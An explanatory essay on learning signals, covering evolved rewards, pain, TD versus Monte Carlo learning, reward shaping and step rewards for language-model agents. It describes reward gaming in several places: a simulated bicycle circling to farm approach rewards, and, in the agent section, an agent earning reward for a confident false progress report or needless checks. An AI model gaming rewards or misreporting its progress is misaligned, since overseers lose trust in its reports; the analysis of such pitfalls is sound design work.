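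These gains are estimates from a model fitted to past tests, and nobody ran Bing under both strategies to check them. Software faults can also produce very large false effects, and a few of those would make the tails look fatter than they are. The researchers limited their data to similar kinds of ideas partly to reduce such problems, and they warned against applying the result to new products or anti-poverty programmes.

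### Small training runs as a test of data

Developers of language models have to choose a data recipe before the expensive part of training begins. A recipe specifies which sources of text to use, how to filter them and how to remove duplicates. Training a full-sized model on every recipe would cost too much, so developers compare recipes by training small models and hope that the best one will also be best for the full-sized model.

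Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested how often small models can be used to predict which of two training data recipes will work better for a larger model. They trained models on 25 recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), with three random starts for each. For every pair of recipes, they checked whether the one that did better in small models also did better in billion-parameter models, judged by average accuracy on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. With 150-million-parameter models, the better recipe was the same for about 80% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

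Training computation grows with parameters times tokens, and Magnusson and colleagues used 100 tokens per parameter at every size. A model with 15% of the parameters therefore needs about 2% of the computation. A developer could try all 25 recipes at 150 million parameters with little more than half the computation of one full-sized run, and a single run can't show which recipe is better. The small runs would rank about 60 of the 300 pairs of recipes wrongly, probably most often where two recipes are nearly equal and the mistake matters little.

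Some of these mistakes come from noise, which more random starts would reduce. Others come from bias, because one recipe can lead at small size and fall behind at large size. Training models at several sizes and extending the trend is one way to predict such crossovers. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this method, and none led to better decisions than training at a single small size with the same amount of computation.

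Agreement also varied greatly between question sets. A hundred-thousandth of the full computation was enough to predict the recipes' ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only partly trained billion-parameter models gave useful predictions. The researchers attribute such differences partly to the noise between runs and the spread between recipes.

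On two sets of programming problems, small models get so few answers right that their accuracy gives almost no information. Scoring them instead by the probability they assigned to the correct answer raised agreement from near chance to about 80%. The same change did not help on two sets of mathematics problems, and for models close to full size it often gave worse predictions than accuracy did.

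The comparison is fair in terms of computation, but it only covers models with up to one billion parameters. The largest commercial models are far bigger, and the 80% figure may not hold over a wider gap in size.

### When breadth wins

Testing many candidates roughly is usually better when they differ a lot, the errors are independent, and a wrong choice can be undone.

Testing more candidates or repeating each test doesn't correct an error that all the measurements share. If every worker mistakes huskies for wolves, training the classifier requires a different kind of measurement, such as an expert's opinion on fewer pictures.

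Rough tests lead to more wrong choices, so it matters how easily a choice can be reversed. A genetic algorithm scores its candidates' descendants again in the next generation, and a website's developers can remove a bad feature in an afternoon. A full-sized training run may take months, and the developer can't recover the computation if the recipe was poor. It therefore makes sense to try many recipes in small runs, then test the best few more carefully before committing to one for the full-sized run.

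## Why do animals act on pleasure, pain and appetite and not on reproductive success?

A breeder can judge a bull by his daughters' milk because the breeder keeps the records and makes the decisions, but a wild animal makes its own decisions, many of them before it has any offspring to judge them by. A woman who has her first child at 25 has eaten about 27,000 meals by then, and she can't tell from the birth which of them helped. It may take another 25 years to find out whether that child will have children. Some of the results come after the mother's death, and an animal that dies before breeding can't learn from its failure.

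Natural selection can still work on reproductive success, because no individual has to learn from it. Animals that liked nutritious food left more descendants on average than animals that didn't, and those descendants inherited the preference. A living animal therefore gets a much faster signal, the taste of its food, with the first bite.

### Do animals try to maximise fitness?

Fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who argue that organisms are "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is an inherited trait, such as a liking for sweetness, that spread because it helped ancestors to reproduce. Natural selection can't adjust an animal's behaviour to its current situation, so the animal does what its inherited mechanisms lead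 it to do, whether or not this still helps it reproduce.

A common objection is that this confuses how an animal behaves with why. A chess program only executes instructions, yet the easiest way to predict its moves is to assume that it is trying to reach a strong position. Similarly, an animal might execute adaptations and also maximise its expected fitness as far as its limited information allows. Its mistakes in unfamiliar surroundings would then result from wrong expectations, as some of a chess program's mistakes do.

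Both descriptions can be true of the same animal, but they predict different behaviour when a pleasure no longer leads to offspring. People who wanted as many descendants as possible would rarely use contraception once they understood it, while people who want sex and affection might use it all their lives. Many people who understand contraception choose to have one child or none. Contraception can sometimes raise fitness, since parents with fewer children can do more for each, but that hardly explains having none. If every such decision counts as a mistaken attempt to maximise fitness, no behaviour could disprove the theory that people are trying to maximise it.

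### What ancestors learned and what the animal can see

Economists have asked why people want food for its own sake and not only as a means to having offspring. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, answer with a principal-agent model. In such models, a principal (usually an employer) sets incentives for an agent (usually a worker) who knows things the principal doesn't. Here the principal is nature, a metaphor for a long process of trial and error, and the agent is the individual animal. Nature's information consists of facts that stayed the same for enough generations for selection to shape desires to fit them, such as that fatty food supplies energy. The animal's information is local, such as where the prey is today and how strong it looks.

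Suppose that over many generations a meal of fruit has added three times as much to fitness as a meal of leaves. A monkey can't observe this, but it can estimate the chance that a distant tree still has fruit. If fruit gives it 3 units of pleasure and leaves, which are always available, give it 1, it will get the most pleasure on average by setting off for the tree whenever that chance is above one third. That is also the best choice for its fitness.

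In Rayo and Robson's model, fitness y depends on an action x and on the state of the world. The letter s stands for the ancestral information and t for the local information. If the animal knew both, a desire for offspring alone would work perfectly. If its desires could depend on every detail of t, selection could attach the right action to each situation, but the list of situations would be immense. Rayo and Robson consider both cases unrealistic. They assume that the animal knows only t and that its desires reflect only s, and they prove that a utility function (a number for how much the animal wants each outcome) of the form

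U = y + α(x, s)

leads to the same choice as knowing both. The extra term α is a liking for certain actions in themselves. It matters more when the ancestral information is precise compared with what the animal can find out. The proof assumes, among other things, that a more favourable state of the world makes more of every action worthwhile.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, reached a similar conclusion with a different information structure. An agent that fully understood the world's causes and probabilities would do best if it wanted only descendants. Without that understanding, it does better if it also wants food and sex. They also use this approach to explain why people's desires often depend on tempting options they don't choose, which seems irrational.

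The model implies that selection should build in goals that helped ancestors reproduce almost everywhere they lived and whose value is hard for an individual to work out. Eating when hungry is one such goal, and choosing a mate with a compatible immune system may be another. Nobody is born knowing that this choice affects their children's health, but Rayo and Robson cite a 1995 study as evidence that such mates smell good. Means that vary from place to place, such as the route to a water hole, are better left to learning. People usually want money, too, as a means to other goals.

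Robson (2001) argued that delegating decisions in this way lets an animal respond flexibly to new situations. *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) gives the example of a drive-through breakfast. Evolution could attach pleasure to the relief of hunger that follows the queuing, but not to the queuing itself, because no ancestor ever queued at a drive-through.

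Robson and Samuelson also assume that pleasure has an upper and a lower limit and that animals can't detect very small differences in it. If an animal can tell apart 100 levels of pleasure, and those levels cover outcomes worth 0 to 100 units of fitness, it can detect a difference of one unit. If they cover only outcomes from 40 to 60, where most choices lie, it can detect a difference of a fifth of a unit. Robson and Samuelson show that the animal therefore chooses better if the sensitive part of the scale moves as circumstances change. The animal mustn't foresee this adjustment, because foreseeing it would distort its earlier choices. The pleasure an animal expects can therefore rank its options well but predict its later satisfaction poorly. This could explain why people expect a move to California to make them much happier, although Californians are no happier than anyone else.

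In Rayo and Robson's model, an animal makes a single choice and never learns. The model explains built-in desires by what the animal doesn't know, and doesn't compare how quickly animals improve with different signals. Researchers have made that comparison using simulated animals that learn during a lifetime of fixed length.

### Rewards that beat fitness

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguished between the reward that an agent learns from and the fitness measure they used to judge its life. They defined the optimal reward function for a given kind of agent as the one that produces the highest average fitness over a range of environments. They searched for good reward functions by trying thousands of them.

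In one experiment, the agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares. Food was always in one corner and water in another, and the corners differed between environments. The agent's fitness rose by one for every step on which it wasn't hungry, and a meal satisfied it for only one step. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, the agent had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

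The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. This was the best one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent got 0.04 more reward when it wasn't thirsty, so it had a reason to drink even though drinking didn't count towards its fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst to some degree. But agents that got too much reward for avoiding thirst spent too little time eating.

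The comparison was reasonably fair to the fitness-based rewards. They could take any two values, one for steps that added to fitness and one for all other steps, and the researchers chose the best learning rate and amount of random exploration for each reward function. All the agents also lived equally long. The best reward function did better because it helped the agent learn sooner what to do.

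In another experiment, food was kept in two boxes, and the agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in that time could add to its fitness. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made being hungry with a box half open slightly less unpleasant (−0.01) than other hungry states (−0.05). Agents with this reward practised opening the empty boxes and ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared, while agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn how to get the food. Singh and colleagues compare the early practice to play.

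*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer account of this work by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, adds an experiment with a simulated bird. The bird lived on a grid of nine squares with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, a new one appeared at the end of another. The bird could see a worm only when they were on the same square. It planned its moves using a model of its surroundings that left out which corridors it had recently checked.

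The reward had two parts, one for eating and one for doing something the bird hadn't done lately. The second part, novelty, was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty. The table gives the average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps, over 200 simulated environments.

| Reward | Worms eaten |
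|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random moves) | 60.5 |
| Eating and novelty | 408.7 |

The best reward produced 376 times as many worms as rewarding fitness alone, but only about seven times as many as moving at random. The first ratio exaggerates the advantage because a bird that learned only from eating got stuck waiting where it had found food before. A designer could also have improved the bird's memory. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ran the same task for 200,000 steps and included an agent that kept track of the corridors it had checked. With the best reward, the bird without this memory ate about 65% as many worms per step as that agent.

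Sorg and colleagues also varied how far ahead an agent could plan. In this experiment the bird could see the worm and never needed to look more than eight steps ahead to reach it. They searched for the best reward at each planning depth from zero to nine. With no planning, every agent moved at random, so the reward made no difference. At a depth of eight or more, rewarding fitness alone was optimal. At depths of one to seven, the extra reward for novelty helped a lot, sometimes as much as planning two steps further.

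A long life, like deep planning, reduces an agent's need for intermediate rewards. An agent that can learn indefinitely in an unchanging environment, and can represent that environment properly, will eventually learn the best behaviour from a reward for fitness alone. Intermediate rewards help agents that have too little time, foresight or memory to do this.

These comparisons all give the agents equal lifetimes, but they don't count the steps needed to find the reward function. For the boxes, trying 54,000 reward functions in 200 environments for 10,000 steps each takes 108 billion steps, even with only one setting of the learning parameters. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), such exhaustive searches led researchers to look for more efficient methods. The search can still be large. *Exploration Through Introspection* (2026), which applies the 2009 framework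 to agents with models of normal and chronic pain, lists 312,130 candidate rewards for each of two environments. In nature, the equivalent search took place over earlier generations.

### Why pain has to hurt

Pain signals possible damage within a second or so, long before the damage affects an animal's reproduction. People who feel little or no pain show what happens without this signal. Branwen describes Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with rare mutations, who regularly burns and cuts herself doing housework. She broke her arm as a child and wasn't treated until the bone had set at an odd angle. Members of an Italian family, the Marsilis, feel pain only briefly. They have broken many bones but have avoided the worst injuries seen in people who feel no pain. These are individual cases, and doctors are more likely to hear about people who get hurt, but the injuries are what one would expect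 if pain protects the body.

Pain also gives many false alarms. Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, explain this by the smoke detector principle: too much pain often does far less harm than too little. If a burn does 100 times as much harm as pulling a hand away, it is worth pulling away whenever the chance of a burn is above 1%. At a chance of 2%, 49 out of 50 withdrawals are unnecessary, but always pulling away still does less harm on average than never doing so. A signal biased towards alarm can therefore serve an animal better than one that is right more often. Not all pain is useful, however, and chronic pain can last for years without preventing any injury.

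A warning less unpleasant than pain may not be enough to stop people from injuring themselves. Paul Brand, a surgeon who worked with leprosy patients, spent years trying to build a warning system for people who could no longer feel pain. According to Branwen's summary of Brand's book *The Gift of Pain*, the devices were gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and warned the wearer of danger. Patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and the harm lay in the future. When the researchers added electric shocks, some patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again.

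Branwen concludes that pain has to influence people's decisions whether they want it to or not, because people who could turn it off would do so whenever their plans seemed good enough. People can still choose to act despite pain, as they do when they get a vaccination, but it still hurts. The sensation can also occur without the unpleasantness, since some patients who receive morphine after pain has begun report that it is as intense as before but no longer bothers them. If Branwen is right, this state would be dangerous if it were permanent.

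Brand's experience suggests this but doesn't prove it. Nobody compared similar patients with and without an off switch, and patients may ignore a device for other reasons, such as false alarms.

A rival account treats pain as an honest signal within the brain. Biologists call a signal between animals honest if it is reliable, often because faking it would be too great a burden on the sender. Different systems in the brain compete to control behaviour, and on this account the unpleasantness of pain is the burden that makes it a reliable signal that something needs attention. One difficulty is that all parts of a brain belong to the same body and carry the same genes, so it isn't obvious why any of them would send false signals. Brand's devices don't settle the question, because a warning light is both easy to dismiss and little burden to produce.

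*The value of consciousness* makes the related proposal that feelings evolved to signal the approximate value of bodily states and actions for survival and reproduction. An animal can act on such a signal without understanding why injury is bad for it. This proposal explains what pain signals but not why pain is so hard to ignore, since Brand's patients also had a signal of danger and carried on despite it.

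### When the surroundings change

A built-in reward is useful only to the extent that it tracks fitness, and a change in the environment can break that link. Suppose worms began to reappear in one fixed corridor. The simulated bird could stay there and eat at every step, but it would receive a reward of only 0.147 a step. If it toured the grid and repeated each action only every 20 steps, it would receive about 0.94 a step from novelty alone. It would therefore keep exploring and miss most of the food. However, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) cites research in which rewards learned over many lifetimes still worked after the environment's rules changed.

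The human appetite for sugar is an example. Sweetness was a good sign of energy when it came mostly from ripe fruit and honey. Refined sugar provides the same taste in almost unlimited amounts. It has been cheap for roughly two centuries, or about eight generations, so natural selection has had little time to weaken the appetite.

Some parts of this explanation have firmer support than others. Newborn babies already prefer sweet liquids, so the liking doesn't depend on experience with sweets. There is good evidence that too much sugar causes tooth decay and contributes to weight gain. The appetite very plausibly spread because it led our ancestors to energy, but this is an inference about the distant past. It is less clear how far eating sugar reduces the number of children people have, because many of the diseases linked to it appear after those children are born. Sugar is therefore better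 evidence that taste has become a poor guide to health than that it has become a poor guide to reproductive success.

Rayo and Robson point out that fertility fell while incomes rose, so people who could afford more children had fewer. They take this as evidence that people readily give up offspring for other things they want. However, child mortality and access to contraception changed over the same period, and a smaller family may give each child a better start. To measure how much reproductive success people gave up, one would have to follow families for several generations rather than only count births.

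## How can a reinforcement learner improve before the final result is known?

An animal inherits some fast signals, such as its liking for sweetness, but a learner can also make its own by predicting the final result. When the prediction changes, the learner finds out something about what it has just done. A chess player who sees that an attack has failed can learn from the mistake before the game ends.

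Reinforcement learning programs do this by estimating the value of each state, meaning each situation the agent can be in. The value is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it keeps to its current policy. The total it really collects is the return,

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where Rₜ₊₁ is the next reward and the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about a third as much.

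### Waiting for the end or learning at the next step

A Monte Carlo method waits until the episode is over and moves its estimate V of the state's value towards the return:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Gₜ − V(Sₜ)].

Here Sₜ is the state at time t and α, the learning rate, is the fraction of the error that the learner corrects. Temporal-difference (TD) learning waits only one step. It replaces the rest of the return with the current estimate for the next state:

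V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)].

*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, illustrates both rules with a commuter who keeps predicting how long the drive home will take. It starts to rain, the highway is clear, and then a slow truck blocks the road. The drive takes 43 minutes. The last two columns show how many minutes each rule would add to each prediction if α were 1.

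| Situation | Minutes elapsed | Predicted total | Monte Carlo | TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the office | 0 | 30 | +13 | +10 |
| Reaching the car, rain | 5 | 40 | +3 | −5 |
| Leaving the highway | 20 | 35 | +8 | +5 |
| Behind the truck | 30 | 40 | +3 | +3 |
| Entering the home street | 40 | 43 | 0 | 0 |

Each Monte Carlo correction is the final 43 minutes minus a prediction, while each TD correction is the next prediction minus the current one. If the estimates don't change during the drive, the Monte Carlo correction in any row is the sum of the TD corrections from that row down. For the first row, 10 − 5 + 5 + 3 = 13.

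The two rules change the second row in opposite directions. Monte Carlo learning raises the estimate for a rainy start because the drive ended late, although the truck that delayed it had nothing to do with the rain. TD learning lowers the estimate because the highway was clear and the commuter then expected to be home after 35 minutes. If trucks are rare on that road, the TD correction is better. If there is nearly always a truck, the forecast on leaving the highway was too low, and TD learning has carried that error back to the estimate for a rainy start.

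A Monte Carlo target is unbiased but noisy. Its average over many episodes approaches the true value, but each return includes the randomness of every later step. If each of 100 remaining steps adds independent noise with standard deviation σ, and γ is 1, the return has a standard deviation of 10σ. A TD target includes the noise of only one step, but any error in the estimate for the next state biases it until the learner corrects that estimate.

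TD learning also provides feedback much sooner. Suppose a commuter predicts a 30-minute drive, but after 25 minutes is stuck in traffic and expects to need another 25. With TD learning, the commuter can correct the original forecast right away instead of waiting until they get home, as a Monte Carlo method requires. If an agent gets stuck in a loop, the episode may never end, so the agent would learn nothing from it with a Monte Carlo method.

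### What eight games show about a ninth

Sutton and Barto use eight episodes to show that the two methods can reach different answers from the same data. There are two states, A and B, and γ is 1. One episode starts in A, moves to B with a reward of 0, and then ends with another reward of 0. The other seven start in B and end after one step, six with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.

Suppose A is a new opening in a board game, B is a position it leads to, and a win earns a reward of 1. The player has reached B eight times and won six of those games, so Monte Carlo and TD learning both give B a value of 3/4. The player used the new opening in only one of the eight games, and lost. If a program goes through these games repeatedly until its estimates settle, the Monte Carlo method gives A a value of 0, the average return from A. TD learning gives A a value of 3/4, because the only game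 from A went to B, and B has a value of 3/4.

A prediction of zero fits the recorded games perfectly, but 3/4 is the better prediction if the game has the Markov property, meaning that what happens next depends on the current position and not on how the agent reached it. The other seven games then also provide evidence about the opening, and TD learning uses that evidence.

The opening might also use up most of the player's time, and the description of B doesn't include the time remaining. Suppose players who reach B through A win only half their games. If TD learning continues to value A at about 3/4, its squared error is 0.25², or 0.0625. After m games from A, the expected squared error of the Monte Carlo average is 0.25/m. TD learning is better for the first three games, they tie at four, and the Monte Carlo average is better after that. The calculation is the same as for the water company's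 sensor and laboratory. Adding the remaining time to the description of the state would remove the bias.

In a very small task with the Markov property, an agent started in the middle of a row of five positions and moved left or right at random, receiving a reward of 1 if it left the row on the right. Over 100 episodes, averaged over 100 runs, TD estimates were consistently closer to the true values than Monte Carlo estimates based on the same number of episodes.

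### Looking further ahead

A learner can also wait for several rewards before it relies on an estimate. The n-step return is

Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(Sₜ₊ₙ).

With n = 1 this is the TD target, and if n steps reach the end of the episode it is the full return. Suppose every estimate in the row of five positions starts at 0.5 and the agent's first episode goes straight from the middle to the right-hand exit. One-step learning changes only the estimate for the last position before the exit. Two-step learning changes the estimates for the last two positions, and three-step learning changes those for all three positions the agent visited.

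The parameter λ serves the same purpose more smoothly by averaging n-step returns of every length. The n-step return gets a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹, so with λ = 0.5 the one-step return has a weight of 1/2, the two-step return 1/4 and the three-step return 1/8. Setting λ to 0 gives one-step TD learning, and 1 gives the Monte Carlo method.

In a test on a row of 19 positions, intermediate values of n had the lowest error over the first ten episodes. Every setting learned from the same random walks, so none had more or luckier data. Kearns and Singh, in *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates*, explained such results with a limit on the error. In their analysis, learning proceeds in phases. In each phase, the learner observes m new runs from every state and replaces its estimate for that state with the average of their n-step returns. If Δₜ is the largest error in any state's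 value after phase t, and rewards lie between −1 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

Δₜ ≤ [(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)] × √(3 ln(n/δ)/m) + γⁿΔₜ₋₁.

The first term comes from noise in the n rewards and grows with n. The second is the bias from the previous estimates and shrinks as n grows. Applying the formula repeatedly, from a starting error of 1, gives a limit on the error after any number of phases. These are the limits for γ = 0.9, m = 3,000 and δ = 0.1, the values that Kearns and Singh used for their curves.

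| Phases | n = 1 | n = 5 | n = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 40 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

At first the estimates are poor, so the learner should rely on many real rewards. As the estimates improve, shorter returns become better because they add less noise. Kearns and Singh therefore recommend reducing n or λ as the phases accumulate. More runs within each phase shrink only the noise term, so they let the learner use longer returns.

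This is the opposite of the water company's case, where the fast signal was better early and the slow one later. The sensor's bias never changed, but the bias in TD learning comes from the learner's own estimates and fades as they improve. The noise doesn't fade in this analysis, because each phase replaces the old estimates instead of averaging over all the data so far. The analysis also assumes a separate estimate for every state. A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so some of its bias may remain, in which case looking further ahead may stay useful.

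Kearns and Singh checked the prediction on five states arranged in a ring. Larger values of n again reduced the error faster but left a larger final error, and a schedule that lowered n over time beat every fixed value they tried. However, they chose this schedule using the true values of the states, which a real learner doesn't have. They also compared methods by the number of runs, which favours long returns when steps are limited, because a 25-step return uses 25 steps of each run and a one-step return uses only one.

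### Rewards for getting closer

The methods so far make better use of the rewards a task already has. A designer can also add rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping, but this can go wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes an example from Randløv and Alstrøm, who wanted a program to learn to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

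If the goal is far away, a bicycle ridden in a circle with a radius of 30 metres gets about 60 metres closer to the goal and then moves 60 metres back. If the rider earns one point per metre of approach and loses none for retreat, each lap earns about 60 points, and the rider can keep circling indefinitely. Subtracting one point per metre of retreat would reduce the total for each lap to zero.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this remedy. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

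γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng and colleagues proved that adding these rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. To see why, write out the discounted extra rewards along a path through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each bracket adds a term that the next one subtracts, starting with γΦ(s₁), so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the final state has zero potential, or if the path is infinite with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the total is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount and the policies keep the same ranking.

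A bicycle that starts 100 metres from the goal shows the same thing with γ = 1. If it rides to 80 metres from the goal, drifts back to 90 and then reaches the goal, it earns 20 − 10 + 90 = 100 points. It also earns 100 if it rides straight there.

The γ in the formula is necessary when the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose two neighbouring states have potentials of 0 and 10, and γ is 0.9. If the designer rewarded only the difference in potential, a trip there and back would have a discounted total of 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, and the agent could gain reward by going back and forth. With the correct formula, the two steps give rewards of 9 and −10, so the discounted total is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.

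Ng and colleagues showed that only extra rewards of this form are safe without further assumptions about the task. Other extra rewards, such as the simulated bird's reward for novelty, can be harmless in particular tasks but have no such guarantee.

The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how quickly an agent will find it. In a maze, a potential based on straight-line distance can draw an agent into a dead end near the goal, and the agent may take longer to find the way out than it would have without shaping. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. Every best action would then earn an average shaped reward of zero and every other action would earn less, so the agent would need to look only one step ahead. A designer who knew those values would have little need for learning, but a rough estimate can still help. The TD error, Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ), has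 the same form as a shaped reward, with the learner's own value estimate, V, as the potential.

### Rewarding nearly correct work

An agent can also start earning rewards sooner if the designer lowers the requirement for a reward. Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023) analysed this in *The RL Perceptron* with a simple agent, a single-layer network that makes a series of left-or-right choices. A second network defines the correct choice each time, but the agent's only feedback is whether it gets a reward at the end of the episode. In one set of simulations, each episode had 13 choices and the agent earned a reward if it got at least n right.

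An untrained agent gets each of its 13 choices right half the time. If all 13 must be right, it earns a reward once in 8,192 episodes. If ten are enough, it earns one about once in 22. Without penalties, the agent learns only from rewarded episodes, so requiring all 13 leaves it with almost nothing to learn from at first.

Later in training, the lax condition becomes a problem because it reinforces mistakes along with correct choices. When the agent gets 90% of its choices right, requiring only ten correct choices rewards 97% of episodes, and about three quarters of those contain at least one mistake. The strict condition rewards only 25% of episodes, all of them perfect. Patel and colleagues found that lower values of n sped up early learning but reduced final accuracy. Their equations for the average course of learning closely matched the simulations.

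A perfect agent would earn the reward every time under either condition, so the lax condition doesn't change which policy is best. But it gives a careless policy almost as much reward as a perfect one, so the agent learns less from the difference. An agent may therefore not reach the best policy even when that policy stays the same.

Patel and colleagues found similar behaviour in a modified version of the video game Bossfight, in which the agent had to dodge projectiles for 100 steps. Agents that trained with four lives improved sooner than agents that trained with one. When the researchers tested both groups with one life, those trained with one life eventually did better. The results came from ten repetitions.

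A second experiment, with Pong, was less conclusive. The agent earned a reward only if it kept the ball in play for a set number of steps, and higher numbers took longer to learn. Agents that had to last 50 steps began to improve faster than those that had to last 30, and those that had to last 70 improved faster still. Agents that had to last 90 steps hadn't overtaken the others when the researchers ran out of computing time, so the final accuracies are unknown.

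The researchers plotted the Pong results by both episodes and steps, because the fair measure depends on which of the two most needs to be kept low. Episodes matter more if someone has to carry a robot back to its starting place after every attempt, and steps matter more if each movement wears out the robot. Strict conditions were slower on both measures, and by a larger margin in steps.

Penalties for failure also helped the simple agent early on by letting it learn from unsuccessful episodes, but large penalties could trap it at a low level of skill. A better way to speed up learning was to begin with short episodes and lengthen them as the agent improved. The agent still had to get every choice right, but the early episodes had fewer choices. The model leaves out an important difficulty of most real tasks, which is that an early mistake changes the situations the agent sees next.

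### Steps and outcomes in language-model agents

Language models now often work as agents that take many steps, such as searching through files, editing a program and running its tests. An outcome reward scores only the finished work, and the simplest way to train on it is a Monte Carlo method that gives every step the same credit. A step reward scores each step separately.

One way to reward each step is by how much it changes the estimated chance of success. Suppose an agent trying to fix a bug starts with a 30% chance of success. Finding the right file raises the chance to 60%, a bad edit lowers it to 20%, a correction raises it to 90%, and passing the tests raises it to 100%. The step rewards are 0.3, −0.4, 0.7 and 0.1. They add up to 0.7, the final result of 1 minus the initial estimate of 0.3, because the estimates in between cancel, as in reward shaping. An outcome reward measured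 against the same starting point would credit every step with 0.7, including the bad edit.

The estimates take computation, however. A developer can return to each intermediate point, let the model finish the task 16 times and count the successes. If the true chance of success is 60%, the estimate has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. For a task of 20 equally long steps, estimating the chance before every step takes 3,360 extra steps, so one attempt with step rewards uses as much computation as 169 ordinary attempts. A comparison that counts only attempts would make step rewards look far more efficient than they are. A fair comparison would test whether the model learns more from one attempt with step rewards than from the outcomes of 169 ordinary attempts.

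Step rewards could be worthwhile if a task is long and the agent often makes one decisive mistake in otherwise good work. They help less when success is very rare. If the model succeeds 1% of the time from some point, there is an 85% chance that all 16 continuations will fail, and the developer will then learn almost nothing about the step that led there.

A second network that predicts the chance of success takes much less compute to run. The developer then accepts some bias in exchange for less noise, as in TD learning. Suppose each step's reward is the change in the network's estimate, and a confident but false progress report from the agent raises that estimate from 30% to 90%. The agent gains 0.6 for the report but loses 0.9 when the tests fail, so its total is −0.3, the same as for any other failed attempt. This discourages false reports only if training credits each step with all the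 rewards that follow it. If each step gets credit only for its own reward, training still rewards the false report.

Giving a fixed bonus for every step that looks correct removes the protection. With a bonus of 0.1 per step, an agent could get as much reward from ten needless checks as from a successful result worth 1. Verifiers that make mistakes, or people who approve steps that merely look sensible, can add errors. But even a perfectly accurate judge of single steps would not fix the problem with the bonus, because each needless check may be correct in itself.

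## What does delay cost, even when the signal is accurate?

An accurate signal can still cause problems for a learner if it arrives late. The learner has to keep making decisions while it waits. When the feedback comes, it describes an earlier situation, so a correction based on it may overshoot. If the learner has changed in the meantime, the feedback is about choices the learner might no longer make.

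### Decisions made while waiting

Researchers measure the loss from poor decisions as regret, which is the total reward the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have received minus the total the learner received. Suppose a bookshop varies its recommendations, and 640 customers finish the book it recommended to them. If 700 would have finished had the shop recommended the best single title to everyone, its regret is 60.

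*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) showed that the effect of delay on regret depends on whether the world stays the same. If all outcomes come from one fixed distribution, delay only adds a term to the regret. With a delay of 99 rounds, the learner makes 99 more decisions before it learns anything, but then receives feedback every round. If outcomes can follow any sequence, even one designed to mislead the learner, delay multiplies the regret. Such a sequence can change every 100 rounds, just as feedback on the last change begins to arrive.

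One way to handle a delay of d rounds is to run d + 1 copies of a learning method in turn, so that each copy has its feedback before its next decision. If the method's regret without delay is at most f(n) after n rounds, the copies together have a regret of at most

(d + 1) × f(n/(d + 1)).

When f(n) is √n, as is typical, this limit equals √((d + 1)n). For 10,000 rounds and a delay of 99, it rises from 100 to 1,000. If the environment didn't change, it would rise to only about 200, ignoring constants. These are worst-case limits, so actual regret may be much lower.

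### Learning from an earlier sign of the outcome

Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*, studied whether a proxy can reduce this loss. In their example, a shop wants to recommend ebooks that customers will finish within 90 days. New books arrive every day, and the shop has to make many predictions about a popular one before its first outcome is known. But the shop can see after one day how far each buyer has read.

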